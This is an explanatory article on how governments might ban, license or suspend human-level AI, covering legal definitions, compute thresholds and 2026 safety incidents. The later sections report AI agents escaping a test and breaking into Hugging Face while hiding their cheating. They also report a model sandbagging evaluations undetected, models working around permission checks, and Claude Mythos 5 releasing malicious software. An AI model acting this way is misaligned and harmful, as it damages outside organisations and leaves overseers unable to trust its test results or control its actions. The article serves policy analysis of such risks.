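# Government bans and licensing for human-level AI after a safety concern

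## Background: how AI models are built, tested and restricted

When an AI model raises a safety concern, a government can suspend access to it, require a license for it, send officials to examine it, or temporarily or permanently halt the development of similar models. Whether to take such measures has become a pressing question as AI approaches human level. Human-level AI, also called human-equivalent AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a general-purpose AI system that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks. In the United States, a government order took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, and in September a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought the idea of halting development to Congress.

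The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. Only a handful of companies make them, through a fairly regular series of steps. What a government can usefully do depends a good deal on which step a model has reached.

### Weights, compute, safeguards and jailbreaks

A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, training works by adjusting these numbers when the model makes mistakes on examples. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable chips can run the model without the developer's involvement.

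Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and that of the later GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

Safeguards are protections that developers add to keep a model from doing harm or helping with it. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they also filter its inputs and outputs and monitor its use. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks are crude, such as rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers have made jailbreaking harder. In September 2026 Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for its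 model Claude Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less severe ones.

### From plan to general release

In the planning stage, the developer decides how large the model will be, gathers data and secures chips and power, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. A state can ask to be notified at this point. Belfield sketches how this duty might grow. Companies would first have to tell the government about a planned training run, later submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), and eventually wait for approval. Nuclear plant operators already write safety cases, and rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already need advance approval.

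Nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, so governments have used training compute as a stand-in for danger. The US rules of 2023 set the line at 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield's case for this approach assumes that progress will keep coming from ever larger training runs. Belfield grants that the case would weaken if algorithms improved sharply or if developers could spread training over many sites. Some of that has happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements now come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from computing power spent while the model works on an answer. Developers can also train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. A compute threshold still catches the biggest training runs, but it can miss capable models made in other ways.

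Training has two phases. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model processes billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, testing it between rounds. Training is an attractive stage to regulate because the data centers are huge, expensive and hard to hide. Belfield suggests that their operators report usage to auditors, and describes a proposal to check the reports by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is working on. A government could halt a run that breaks the rules before the model has any customers, but this would not undo the training already done, since developers save snapshots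 of a model along the way.

Next, the company's own staff start using the model, often well before any outsider sees it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. They point out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards. Some are "helpful-only" models, built to comply with any request. Internal versions may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as access to the company's code or the ability to launch training runs. A model that helps design its successor does so at this stage, before rules on release apply.

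Rules for this stage are recent and thin. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. By January 2026 Kwon and Casper could compare four sets of rules, and they found gaps in all of them:

- The EU's AI Act seems to reach systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with an exception for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research.
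- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both address internal use explicitly. They leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, and they ask for summaries of risk without the test data behind them.
- A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system externally.

A state that wants to act at this stage must first know that the model exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report such models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Rules in other industries go further. Kwon and Casper note that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must send trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing begins.

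Safety testing overlaps with internal use, though OpenAI now does some of it beforehand. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company has added an alignment evaluation, a check on whether the model behaves as intended, that can block internal use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and gave outside evaluators versions with and without training against harmful answers. Its monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. One outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached, which Anthropic rated as low in severity.

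At this stage a state can demand test results, run its own tests, or make release depend on the results. Belfield calls the last option a release gate, at which an unsatisfied regulator could require further tests, stronger safeguards or more post-training. The United States has a voluntary version under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which asks developers to give the government 30 days of access to a new model before other trusted partners receive it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A release gate depends on reliable tests, but OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection.

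A limited release gives only selected customers access to a model. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a restricted set of organizations first and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic divides access by product. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and is available only to people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. An official who objects to Mythos therefore has to decide whether an order should cover the weights, and so both products, or only Mythos.

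After general release, anyone can use the model, usually through a website or a programming interface. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can cut off access if a government orders it to. With open-weight models, anyone can download the weights. Nobody can recall them once they are published, and users can remove the safeguards more easily, so a government must act before publication to restrict these models effectively.

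### The scale of measures

The table sets out the main measures, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What it means for AI | Example from another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer tells the government about an activity, such as a large training run, but needs no permission | US contractors give the authorities notice before they strip asbestos from a large building |
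| Disclosure | The developer publishes information about a model or gives it to a regulator | Food makers print ingredients and nutritional values on the packet |
| Audit | An auditor, meaning an outside private reviewer, checks the developer against a standard | Accountants examine the yearly accounts of companies on the stock market |
| License | The developer must obtain permission before training or releasing a model, and the government can refuse or withdraw it | A drug company needs FDA approval before it sells a new medicine |
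| Suspension order | The government stops access to a particular model, usually for a limited time | US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes |
| Pause, or moratorium | The government halts a class of development until a set date or condition | The US government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for some months after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill |
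| Ban | The government prohibits an activity with no built-in end | The United States banned lead paint for household use in 1978 |

The ranking is only approximate. A license that no applicant can obtain amounts to a ban, and a week-long suspension may burden a developer less than a slow licensing process. A voluntary scheme can also become de facto licensing if developers wait for government approval that no law requires.

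A license and a suspension order also differ in who has to make the case. A developer that needs a license must satisfy the regulator before going ahead, so any delay holds the developer back. A suspension order applies to a model already in use, and the government has to find a reason to step in. In both cases officials need information, some of which may come from inspectors, who are government officials with legal power to enter premises, examine systems and demand records.

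### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI now does work that recently only specialists could do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the models solved two problems in black hole physics during prerelease testing. The models also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, putting it into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted the release of GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." That model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

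AI is also speeding up the development of more AI. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). In September, Anthropic still judged Mythos 5.1 to be much less capable than its own researchers and engineers. A model can surpass specialists at some tasks and trail them at others, so a law that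 applies to "human-level AI" may already need to specify which tasks count.

### History: licensing proposals, 2023 to January 2025

The best-known early call for licensing AI in the United States came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On May 16, 2023, he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman preferred a threshold based on capabilities to one based on computing power, but was reluctant to name the capabilities that caused concern when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him. Six days after the hearing, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems and require audits, according to the law firm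 Pillsbury.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a legislative outline for licensing AI developers. The text from Blumenthal's office would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. A license would have required programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have worked under strict conflict-of-interest rules. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, but Congress enacted no licensing system.

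President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, required developers of the largest models to notify the government of training runs and share safety test results, but it did not create a license. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, ending the notification requirement. OpenAI chief Sam Altman had changed his message by May 2025, when he testified before the Senate again and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

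## What a law can mean by human-level AI

A law that restricts human-level AI has to state which systems it covers. American drafters have tried four ways: comparing a system with people, listing abilities that make it dangerous, counting the operations used to train it, and leaving an agency to set a threshold. The choice matters because a model can be banned under one definition and unregulated under another.

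### Comparison with people

Sanders and Casar want to ban "artificial superintelligence" permanently and to pause work on other advanced systems. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places it a step beyond AGI. The sponsors began with a broader definition. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system that only matches people is human-level AI, so a ban using this definition would also cover human-level AI.

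The bill they introduced on September 23 appears to be narrower. The Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, gives the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) and Roll Call also use "exceeds". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) cites the bill text and describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

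The introduced bill probably bans systems that exceed people, and "match or exceed" probably belongs to an earlier draft. Four matching accounts are fairly good evidence of this, although a reporter could easily shorten "match or exceed" to "exceeds". Sanders's own staff did much the same on September 3. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, they told the press that the ban would cover systems that "surpass human intelligence", while the summary of the same day had the wider wording. But there are other signs of redrafting, and the legislation was still "forthcoming" on September 3, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The summary referred to "a broad range" of domains, but Stan's later account refers to "most" domains. The other half of the definition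 also seems to have changed. It originally covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government, and both Cappelletti and Stan now report "destruction or disempowerment".

Neither wording specifies which people to compare the system with. A model might draft contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers. In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders described the target as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", which implies a comparison with the best person at each task. In an interview excerpt from Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar instead described superintelligence as AI that "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". That description might cover a mediocre program that copies itself faster than anyone can delete it, but it would exclude a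 brilliant one that shuts down on request.

Definitions from outside Congress are more exact on some points. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* presented a new definition of AGI that compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted areas of mental ability, such as reasoning, memory and vision. This gives legislators a comparison group and a score, but someone still has to choose the tests. OpenAI's charter, which a senator quoted in a speech available on the government site GovInfo, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A court could check this against job descriptions and wages, but the answer would change with the labor market, and an ability that nobody pays for, such as taking over a computer network without permission, would hardly count.

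The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, has its own definition of artificial superintelligence, with more conditions. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills, the system must be able to operate autonomously for long periods, show superhuman cognitive performance across domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. LegiSletter's *S. 2938* has "match or exceed" in place of "superhuman", so accounts of this bill contain the same ambiguity. Requiring all three conditions makes the category much smaller. It would exclude a model that equals people at every written task but can't stay on task alone for more than a few hours. S. 2938 uses the definition mainly to direct research and advice to Congress, so some vagueness does little harm. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a developer who misjudges the boundary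 could face up to 20 years in prison.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On September 29, 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, an executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which gave the term yet another meaning. President Trump had explained the week before that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reports. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'* (November 2026).

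Legal definitions of AI are very broad. *The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 House discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, includes any artificial system that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to datasets", as an email spam filter does. A spam filter would therefore count as Super Intelligence in the executive branch's terminology, while Sanders and Casar would reserve the term for systems that rival or surpass the human mind.

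The new name does not widen the proposed ban, because a statute's own definitions govern its words. The name does make official documents harder to read. A federal report on "Super Intelligence" in hospitals, for instance, may concern software that sorts appointment requests. The confusion could matter more abroad, because Sanders has urged Trump to agree with President Xi Jinping on a ban on superintelligence. American negotiators would now have to explain that the ban would not cover everything their own government calls "Super Intelligence".

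### Lists of dangerous abilities

A legislator can avoid comparing AI with people by naming the abilities that cause concern. Senator Ossoff pressed Altman to name such abilities in 2023. Roll Call reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan, drawing on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The two accounts leave some doubt about whether one such ability would make a system illegal or only bring it under closer watch.

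In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has drafted a similar bill. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligent AI and monitor and restrict its precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it in Parliament as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

The attraction of a list is that it ties the law to the harm. Officials need not decide whether a model is as clever as a person if they can show that it helps people to make nerve gas. The difficulty is that every ability on the list comes in degrees:

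- "Uplift" needs a baseline. A model that explains textbook chemistry gives some help to a would-be poisoner, and so does a library. A workable rule would specify how much help, beyond what a search engine gives, and whether the person asking is a novice or a trained chemist.
- Deception is already within reach of current systems. GPT-6 Astra's undetected underperformance in evaluations is one example. Axios recounts another, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face for answers and tried to hide their cheating.
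- Self-modification might mean only that a running system changes its own weights. It might also cover a model that writes training code for its successor, which is now ordinary work at the leading companies.

Read literally, the list could cover most frontier models of 2026. Drafters could avoid this by setting thresholds, such as a measured rise in a novice's success at a dangerous task, but they would have to write a separate one for each ability and revise them as tests improved.

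Deception also undermines tests for other abilities. If a model can underperform on purpose, a poor result on a weapons test does not show that it lacks the ability. A regulator could reasonably treat success on a test as proof of an ability, but failure as much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The September 3 summary suggests a remedy short of a ban, in which the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. For that to work, officials would need to know whether training had erased the ability or only taught the model not to show it.

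### Training compute

S. 2938 defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" mainly by the amount of computation used to train it. According to Congress Docket, the threshold is more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations stops a developer from avoiding the rule by changing its number format. The Sanders–Casar bill sets a lower threshold for its pause, at 10²⁵ operations or more, according to Stan. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also uses 10²⁵. A general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to have "systemic risk", but the developer may argue otherwise.

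A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For the usual kind of language model the rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it processes. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

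Training a model with one trillion (10¹²) parameters on 20 trillion (2 × 10¹³) tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations, so S. 2938 covers it. Training the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the bill does not cover it. The model reaches the bill's threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, but its abilities do not change noticeably at that point.

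If better algorithms and data made training three times as efficient, a developer could match the 20-trillion-token model's abilities with a third of the operations, or 4 × 10²⁵. S. 2938 would apply to the original model but not to the new one. To keep covering models of that ability, Congress would have to lower the threshold by the same factor, to about 3.3 × 10²⁵.

| Training run | Operations | At or above 10²⁵ (Sanders–Casar pause) | Above 10²⁶ (S. 2938) |
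|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, by Belfield's estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Equal of the 20-trillion-token model after a threefold efficiency gain | 4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The same after three such gains in a row | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion active per token, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

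The last row reflects a common design, the mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The formula counts only these active parameters, so a very large model can fall well below the higher threshold. The lower threshold is less affected by these problems, but it also covers GPT-4, a 2023 model that is now far behind the frontier. As computing gets cheaper and more companies can afford large training runs, any fixed threshold will cover more of these weaker models.

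Legislators have tried to fix some of the problems with compute thresholds. California's 2024 bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, added a cost test: a model had to pass a compute threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. This would have spared small companies, but the rule would have lapsed once the price of a large run dropped below $100 million, whatever the model could do. California's later law, SB 53, counts the computing power of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its 10²⁶ line, so it still covers effort that developers move from pre-training to post-training. S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition by rule, subject to the approval of Congress, according to Congress Docket. This gives elected members the final decision, but a threefold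 gain in efficiency could well arrive before they vote.

### A threshold set by an agency

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves officials to decide when an AI model counts as a "covered frontier model". The White House order of June 2, 2026 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials, and the order gives no figure for it. Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.

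If an agency measures what a model can do, the number of operations used to build it doesn't matter, so a developer can't avoid the threshold through efficiency gains or clever designs. Officials can move the threshold without waiting for Congress, and keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass it. However, a company can't tell in advance whether its model will be covered, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats two companies alike. The benchmark also covers only one field, so a model that was poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model even if it could guide someone through making a pathogen.

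These defects are tolerable because the designation has so few consequences. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory license. The order even directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to ease access to covered frontier models, where appropriate, for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, since a model that finds security flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender. A secret threshold would be a much weaker basis for a ban with prison terms, because people have to be able to find out what the law forbids.

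### Hard cases

The Sanders–Casar comparison with people should not cover a system that outperforms every living mathematician but can do little else, because mathematics is one domain. But both versions of the definition refer to "domains or tasks", and mathematics includes many tasks, such as proving theorems, finding counterexamples and checking proofs. A prosecutor could call that a broad range. That reading seems strained, and replacing "or" with "and" would rule it out. A compute rule would cover the system if its training run was large enough, even if the system was harmless. The cyber benchmark might also apply to it if its mathematical ability extended to breaking encryption.

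Real models raise a milder version of the problem. Anthropic's November 2026 models could formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, yet two months earlier the company had judged a close predecessor, Mythos 5.1, to fall well short of its own staff. METR's estimate of faster progress likewise concerns well-defined tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. An expert-level score on such tasks shows little about whether a model could choose a research question or notice after three weeks that a project had gone wrong.

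A legislator who compares AI with people needs many tests and a rule for combining the scores. If the rule averages them, a high score in mathematics can make up for a low one in judgment. If it requires a minimum score in every area, a developer could keep a very capable system exempt from the law by leaving it unable to interpret pictures.

Distillation is the hardest case for the compute rule. Suppose a small model with 100 billion parameters learns from 5 trillion tokens written by a one-trillion-parameter model. By the formula, training the small model takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹², or 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both American thresholds. Writing the text takes the large model about two operations per parameter per token, or 10²⁵ in all. If the law counts that work, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ and the Sanders–Casar pause applies. If it also counts the training of the large model, at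 1.2 × 10²⁶, the total is 1.33 × 10²⁶ and S. 2938 applies as well. No one total is the true one, although the full count best reflects where the small model's abilities came from, and a company that bought the text might be unable to calculate it. Definitions based on abilities avoid this problem, provided that a regulator knows the small model exists and tests it.

Some models become capable only when someone gives them tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes that serves as memory, or a program that runs many copies in parallel. Adding tools takes no training compute, so it doesn't change the operation count. The September 3 summary addresses this case by covering systems that "can easily be modified" to reach human level. Without that clause, a developer could evade the law by selling a model and its tools separately and leaving customers to combine them. The clause would also cover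 a model held back only by its safeguards, such as Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as the less restricted Mythos 5.1.

Under the clause, however, a model that is legal at release could become illegal months later because a stranger had written a better program to run it. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers could then cut off access, but the publisher of an open-weight model could not, and would need to predict every easy improvement that others might find. A fairer rule might judge a model by the tools available at release and require new tests when much better tools appear. Agencies must also decide which tools to include when they run a benchmark, because testing the model alone can badly understate what customers will be able to do with it.

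### Whether the broad definition outlaws models already on sale

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day Sanders and Casar published their summary. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, under the usual meaning of AGI, the summary's wording would have made it illegal to deploy. To defend the release in court, OpenAI would have to argue that Brockman had exaggerated.

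It would have some good arguments. A remark at a product launch is weak evidence of what a model can do, and Brockman did not have the sponsors' definition in mind. Current models are uneven, and if the comparison is with skilled professionals, Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.1 suggests that even very strong systems fall short in important parts of the work. The defense is much harder if the comparison is with an ordinary adult, because the strongest models write, translate, program and do mathematics better than most people, and "a broad range" does not mean every task. On the September 3 wording, the ban probably reached the best models already on sale, though its reach depended on a comparison group the sponsors had not named.

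The change to "exceeds" in "most" domains makes the ban less likely to cover those models, but it probably doesn't exempt them, because the introduced bill has other criteria that could apply. If each precursor characteristic is grounds for a ban, GPT-6 Astra's ability to deceive its testers could be enough, whatever its general intelligence. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed excitement about the "medical breakthroughs" that the technology could bring, so the sponsors evidently do not intend to remove every existing model from the market. Congress could put that intention into effect by applying the ban only to systems that companies first deploy after the law takes effect and sending existing models to the new agency for review.

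The methods also work better in combination than alone. A compute threshold is a good way to decide who must notify the government and submit to tests, because developers can calculate compute in advance and setting the threshold somewhat too low does little harm when it only triggers these duties. Tests of particular abilities are a better basis for the restrictions themselves, with an agency publishing its measurements and updating the test thresholds as models and tools change. Models below the compute threshold, especially distilled ones, would need a separate route into testing, such as a duty to report any model trained largely on the outputs of a covered one. Comparison with people is the least suitable of the four methods as a trigger for criminal penalties, since experts who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether a model has reached human level.

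## Which safety concerns justify government action

Even when a law covers a model, officials need a reason to act against it. A test may reveal a dangerous ability, safeguards around a known ability may fail, the model may already have done harm, or the next model may seem likely to cause harm. These concerns call for different measures because officials have different evidence and different amounts of time in each case.

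### A dangerous ability found in testing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic reported that in testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without a person guiding it. The company gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, in a program called Project Glasswing. No law required Anthropic to restrict access, and the company noted that its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk did not require it either.

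The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how it would perform against a well-defended target.

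The size of the advance depends on the skill. The research organization Epoch AI pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure skill at exploiting known flaws, and estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but heavier searching could explain much of the rise, since Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

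In April a government would have had good evidence of one dangerous skill and mixed evidence of a big advance in another. That probably justified limiting who could use the model, but it was a poor case for withdrawing the model altogether, since defenders wanted the same skills to repair their software.

Anthropic imposed such limits itself, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *After Mythos* that little would compel the next company to do the same. ARI cites OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached OpenAI's own "high" risk rating for cybersecurity. Critics allege that OpenAI released it without some of the safeguards that the rating called for. ARI wants independent testing before release. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* uses stronger language, urging policymakers to treat such cyber abilities as a national security risk that requires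 urgent action.

### Safeguards that fail

A developer can sell a model with a dangerous ability if safeguards keep customers from using that ability. The safety concern is then whether the safeguards work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state tried to spy on about 30 organizations with Claude, after misrepresenting the purpose of the work to the model. A handful of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic shut the campaign down. The company published little technical data that outsiders could use to check its account. The jailbreak report on Claude Fable 5 that preceded the June 2026 shutdown also raised concern about a model's safeguards.

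The seriousness of a failed safeguard depends on what the model can do without it. A jailbreak of a weak model may only embarrass the developer. Officials need to know whether the jailbreak works on the version customers use, what it gives them access to, and how quickly the developer can fix it. If a fix takes two days, the problem may be gone before an order is issued. If the developer has no fix and the ability is dangerous, the case for suspension is strong, and the order can end when the problem is fixed.

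Anthropic could detect the spying campaign because Claude ran on the company's servers. If the group had downloaded an open-weight model of similar ability, no company would have seen the traffic.

### Harm that has already happened

The most serious known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with safeguards reduced, on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined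 the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

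OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before it realized that its models were behind an intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorized internet access to May 26. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance, and the company restarted the tests. By July 11 agents were running code at Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on July 16. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. An alert at OpenAI on July 19 led its staff to connect the intrusion to its models the next day, about nine days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face and almost eight weeks after the first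 unauthorized access.

OpenAI blames the incident on both misaligned behavior and a badly run test. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, a habit that earlier training had reinforced. OpenAI also ran the test without switching on the monitors that check a model's written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

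Better precautions would probably have prevented the break-in, but their absence does not explain the agents' conduct. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack even though their own reasoning described it as unethical and outside their task, while a few others declined.

### The other test incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had found three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organizations. The earliest of the three dated from April. Two of the organizations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which its first review had missed and which had gone unnoticed since January.

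All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by September it had changed its mind. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly describing the setting as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record and added evidence that the setting was real, the model's behavior barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still believes proper isolation would have prevented them.

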